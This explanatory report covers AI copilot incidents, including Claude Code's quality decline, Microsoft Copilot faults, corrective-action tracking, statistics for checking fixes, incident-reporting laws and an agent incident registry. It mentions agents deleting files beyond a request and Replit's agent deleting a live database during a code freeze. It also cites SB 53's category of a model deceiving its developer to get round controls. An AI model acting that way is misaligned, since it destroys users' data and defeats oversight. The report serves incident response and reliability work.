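### Anthropic's promises and its users' complaints

Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact public build and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also promised to keep testing the effect of each line of the prompt and to make prompt changes easier to review. Changes that might make the model less intelligent will get a longer trial and a gradual release.

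These measures would probably have caught the length limit. They are less certain to catch another bug like the one that removed reasoning, since tests of public builds had missed it. The developers of the change that introduced that bug might also not have thought the rule about intelligence applied, because the change was meant to save time.

Users objected most to the delay. Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open, saying it had documented the causes in full.

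Rajesh Jethwa, technology chief at the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) that developers most value being told about an incident while it is happening, even before anyone knows the cause. A full explanation after the repair comes too late for someone who has spent a month wondering whether their prompts are at fault. In early March, Anthropic could at least have said that it was investigating the reports.

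Some customers made their own measurements. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes how Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had become quicker to edit files and less likely to read them first, which fits Anthropic's explanation. Nolan cites a security firm that measured a 47% fall in code quality, but doesn't explain how the firm combined defects, security problems and unfinished tasks into one figure. Neither that figure nor Anthropic's 3%, which covers only one of the three changes on one evaluation, is a good estimate of what users lost.

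### Two Microsoft timelines

Microsoft dealt with one Copilot fault in two hours but took weeks to deal with another. The outage of 11 June 2026 was separate from the one that began the next day. Fault CW1226324 let Copilot Chat summarise confidential mail in Sent Items and Drafts.

| Stage | Outage of 11 June | CW1226324 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known date or time | 20:00 UTC, when users lost access | 21 January, when customers reported the fault |
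| First notice | 21:07 UTC | 3 February |
| Repair | Microsoft announced a rollback about 20 minutes later | Microsoft began installing a patch within three hours of logging the fault |
| End | 21:56 UTC | The patch was still reaching some customers on 19 February |

The start and end times of the outage come from Microsoft's *MO1387691* (2026). Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Outage Hits Users Again This Month*, adds that the website Downdetector had received 257 reports by 20:02 and 1,878 by 20:47. Microsoft first posted publicly 20 minutes after the second count and confirmed the recovery about an hour later, at 22:09.

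Office365ITPros dates the first reports of CW1226324 to 21 January, but The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* says it is unclear whether that was the date of the first reports or of the update that caused the fault. If customers did report it then, Microsoft took 13 days to acknowledge the fault, but then only hours to begin a repair.

The label fault was harder to recognise than an outage, in which everyone affected sees an error. Copilot produced a useful summary, so users could spot the fault only if they knew Copilot should have refused to write one. Microsoft's first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which didn't make clear that a security rule had failed. The Stack reports that the alert went largely unnoticed until a news site covered it two weeks later. An alert should name the safeguard that failed,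 so that administrators can judge how urgent the problem is.

Customers also need to know how far a fault reached. TechInformed notes that public copies of Microsoft's notices left out when the defect was introduced, how many customers it affected and how many emails Copilot processed. For the outage, by contrast, Microsoft told users that Copilot in Teams still worked and promised a full report within five business days.

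### From incident reports to corrective action

A *postmortem* is a written account of an incident, its causes and the planned repairs. People may publish one and then forget the repairs. Engineers in other industries use a *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system* (FRACAS), which keeps each failure open until someone has shown that the repair worked.

For the wrong deletions on Tuesday, the example team might enter:

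| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure and severity | Deleted files that the request didn't cover. Users restored all of them |
| Exposure | 12 wrong deletions out of about 125 between 09:00 and 11:00 |
| Versions | Harness 212, prompt 41, model unchanged |
| Cause | The harness passed a folder name to the delete tool instead of a list of files |
| Corrective action | The harness checks every file against the approved list |
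| Owner and proof | The harness engineer, with a new regression test and eight weeks of deletion records |
| Status | Open |

Because every entry has the same fields, the team can also spot small incidents that share a cause. It can then update the FMEA worksheet, for example by raising a failure's occurrence score. Pan and colleagues count retraining, policy changes and narrower permissions as repairs, so each needs the same follow-up as a code change. They also recommend measuring how long the team takes to detect and contain failures. On Tuesday, detection took up to two hours and containment took five minutes, so faster detection would save more files than faster containment.

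### Testing whether a repair worked

To judge whether a fix worked, the team should compare failure rates, because counts also depend on how often the copilot performs the action. If wrong deletions fall from 20 a month to 12 while total deletions fall from 10,000 to 4,000, the failure rate has risen from 2 to 3 per 1,000 deletions.

Even a lower rate may be due to chance. Suppose the assistant makes 40 wrong deletions out of 20,000 in the eight weeks before a repair and 22 out of 20,000 in the eight weeks after it. The rate after the repair is *r* = 0.55 times the old one. For failure counts *x*₁ and *x*₂, an approximate 95% range for the logarithm of the true ratio is

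ln *r* ± 1.96 × √(1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂)

This gives a fall of between 7% and 67%, so the repair seems to have helped.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but they tend to cluster, as they do in a canary release. Statisticians call the extra variation *overdispersion* and measure it with φ, the ratio of the observed variance to the variance expected if failures were independent. The team can estimate φ from its weekly counts and multiply the square root in the formula by √φ. If φ is 2, the range runs from a fall of 74% to a rise of 15%, so the team can no longer be confident that the repair helped.

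The same problem arises in the self-driving data that Pan and colleagues analysed, which record each time a car left autonomous mode. They estimated how the rate at which each company's cars did so per mile changed from month to month, allowing for overdispersion. The ranges below are calculated from their estimates and standard errors.

| Company | Estimated monthly change | φ | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
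| Waymo | −2.1% | 2.03 | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | −7.0% | 1.09 | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | −13.6% | 2.99 | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | +0.8% | 1.12 | −4% to +5% |

Waymo's estimate was −0.021 on the logarithmic scale. If the events were independent, its standard error was 0.011, so the apparent improvement was borderline. Allowing for overdispersion raises the standard error to 0.016, and the improvement is no longer distinguishable from chance. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. Pony AI's data were even more overdispersed, but its improvement was large enough to remain clear.

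Waymo still had the lowest rate of the four, but the count misses dangerous driving that didn't end autonomous mode. A count of restored files likewise misses deletions that nobody noticed, so that count may fall after a repair only because users check less carefully.

Teams can also overestimate a repair's effect by comparing the results with an unusually bad week. Suppose wrong deletions average five a week, and the team makes a repair after a week with ten. The next week will probably have fewer even if the repair does nothing. The team should compare the results with a longer period chosen without regard to the spike.

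### Which failures a company must report

Companies may have to report some copilot failures to a government, but the new laws on advanced AI put most of this duty on model developers.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

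- access to, changes to or theft of a model's internal parameters without permission, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model's deception of its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

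The PocketOS deletion, CW1226324 and the Claude Code faults all fall well short of these definitions.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the final version shares some key definitions with California's law but sets a 72-hour deadline. According to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A short deadline therefore does little to prevent a delay like the one in CW1226324, when the company had reports but hadn't yet recognised the fault.

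One of the EU AI Act's two reporting duties applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Providers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the Code's deadlines as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that providers must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

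The other duty, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit decisions. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. In July 2026, however, the EU postponed the main rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products such as medical devices to a later date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in another chapter, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so the duty will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

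A company that uses a copilot is more likely to encounter data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally requires an organisation to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

| Failure | Who may have to report it | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| The example assistant emails salary data to a stranger | The company using it | GDPR, within 72 hours |
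| A recruitment copilot unlawfully rejects applicants | The copilot's provider | EU AI Act, Article 73, probably from December 2027 |
| A copilot's model seriously disrupts a power network | The model's developer | EU AI Act, within two days under the Code |
| A model deceives its developer and materially increases catastrophic risk | The model's developer | SB 53 within 15 days, and RAISE within 72 hours from January 2027 |
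| A copilot deletes a folder or gives worse answers for a month | Usually nobody under these laws | Any duty in the customer's contract |

Most of the failures a company will meet fall in the last row, so its contract should require the copilot's supplier to report faults that affect the company's data or safeguards. The company should also agree to tell the supplier about serious failures, because a model's developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about.

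### What public incident databases can show

Public databases also collect failures that no law requires anyone to report. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents and similar systems, disclosed between 2022 and 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation, and the registry distinguishes actual harm from a demonstration that harm was possible. It lists EchoLeak as a demonstration because there was no documented harm to customers.

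| How the event became known | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks or attempted attacks in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failures without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weaknesses reported to a supplier | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstrations | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve actual harm, but this doesn't mean that 38% of agent failures cause harm. If researchers published another 100 demonstrations, the share would fall without any product becoming safer.

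Using the registry to judge whether human approval works would be just as misleading. Among generative AI systems that took the action themselves, actual harm occurred in 8% of records for copilots that require approval and 54% for fully autonomous systems. But only two of the copilot records describe events from real use, one with an attacker and one without. The rest are mainly reported weaknesses and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm however autonomous the system is. The registry also has no usage figures, so Kumar and colleagues warn against using it to estimate failure rates or how well controls work.

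Databases can also describe the same event differently. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) says the Copilot bug CW1226324 led to privacy breaches, although Microsoft said nobody had gained unauthorised access. A team should read the original sources before counting such an entry as a breach.

California will publish its own anonymised summary of critical safety incidents each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027. The law doesn't require the summary to include usage figures, so it may have the same limitation.

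An incident database is more useful for finding gaps in a team's tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 prompt injection tests. Every test involves an attacker, and the set covers only three of the registry's 12 categories of where an attack or failure can begin. Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze without any attacker, and a copilot that passed all 1,054 tests could still do the same.
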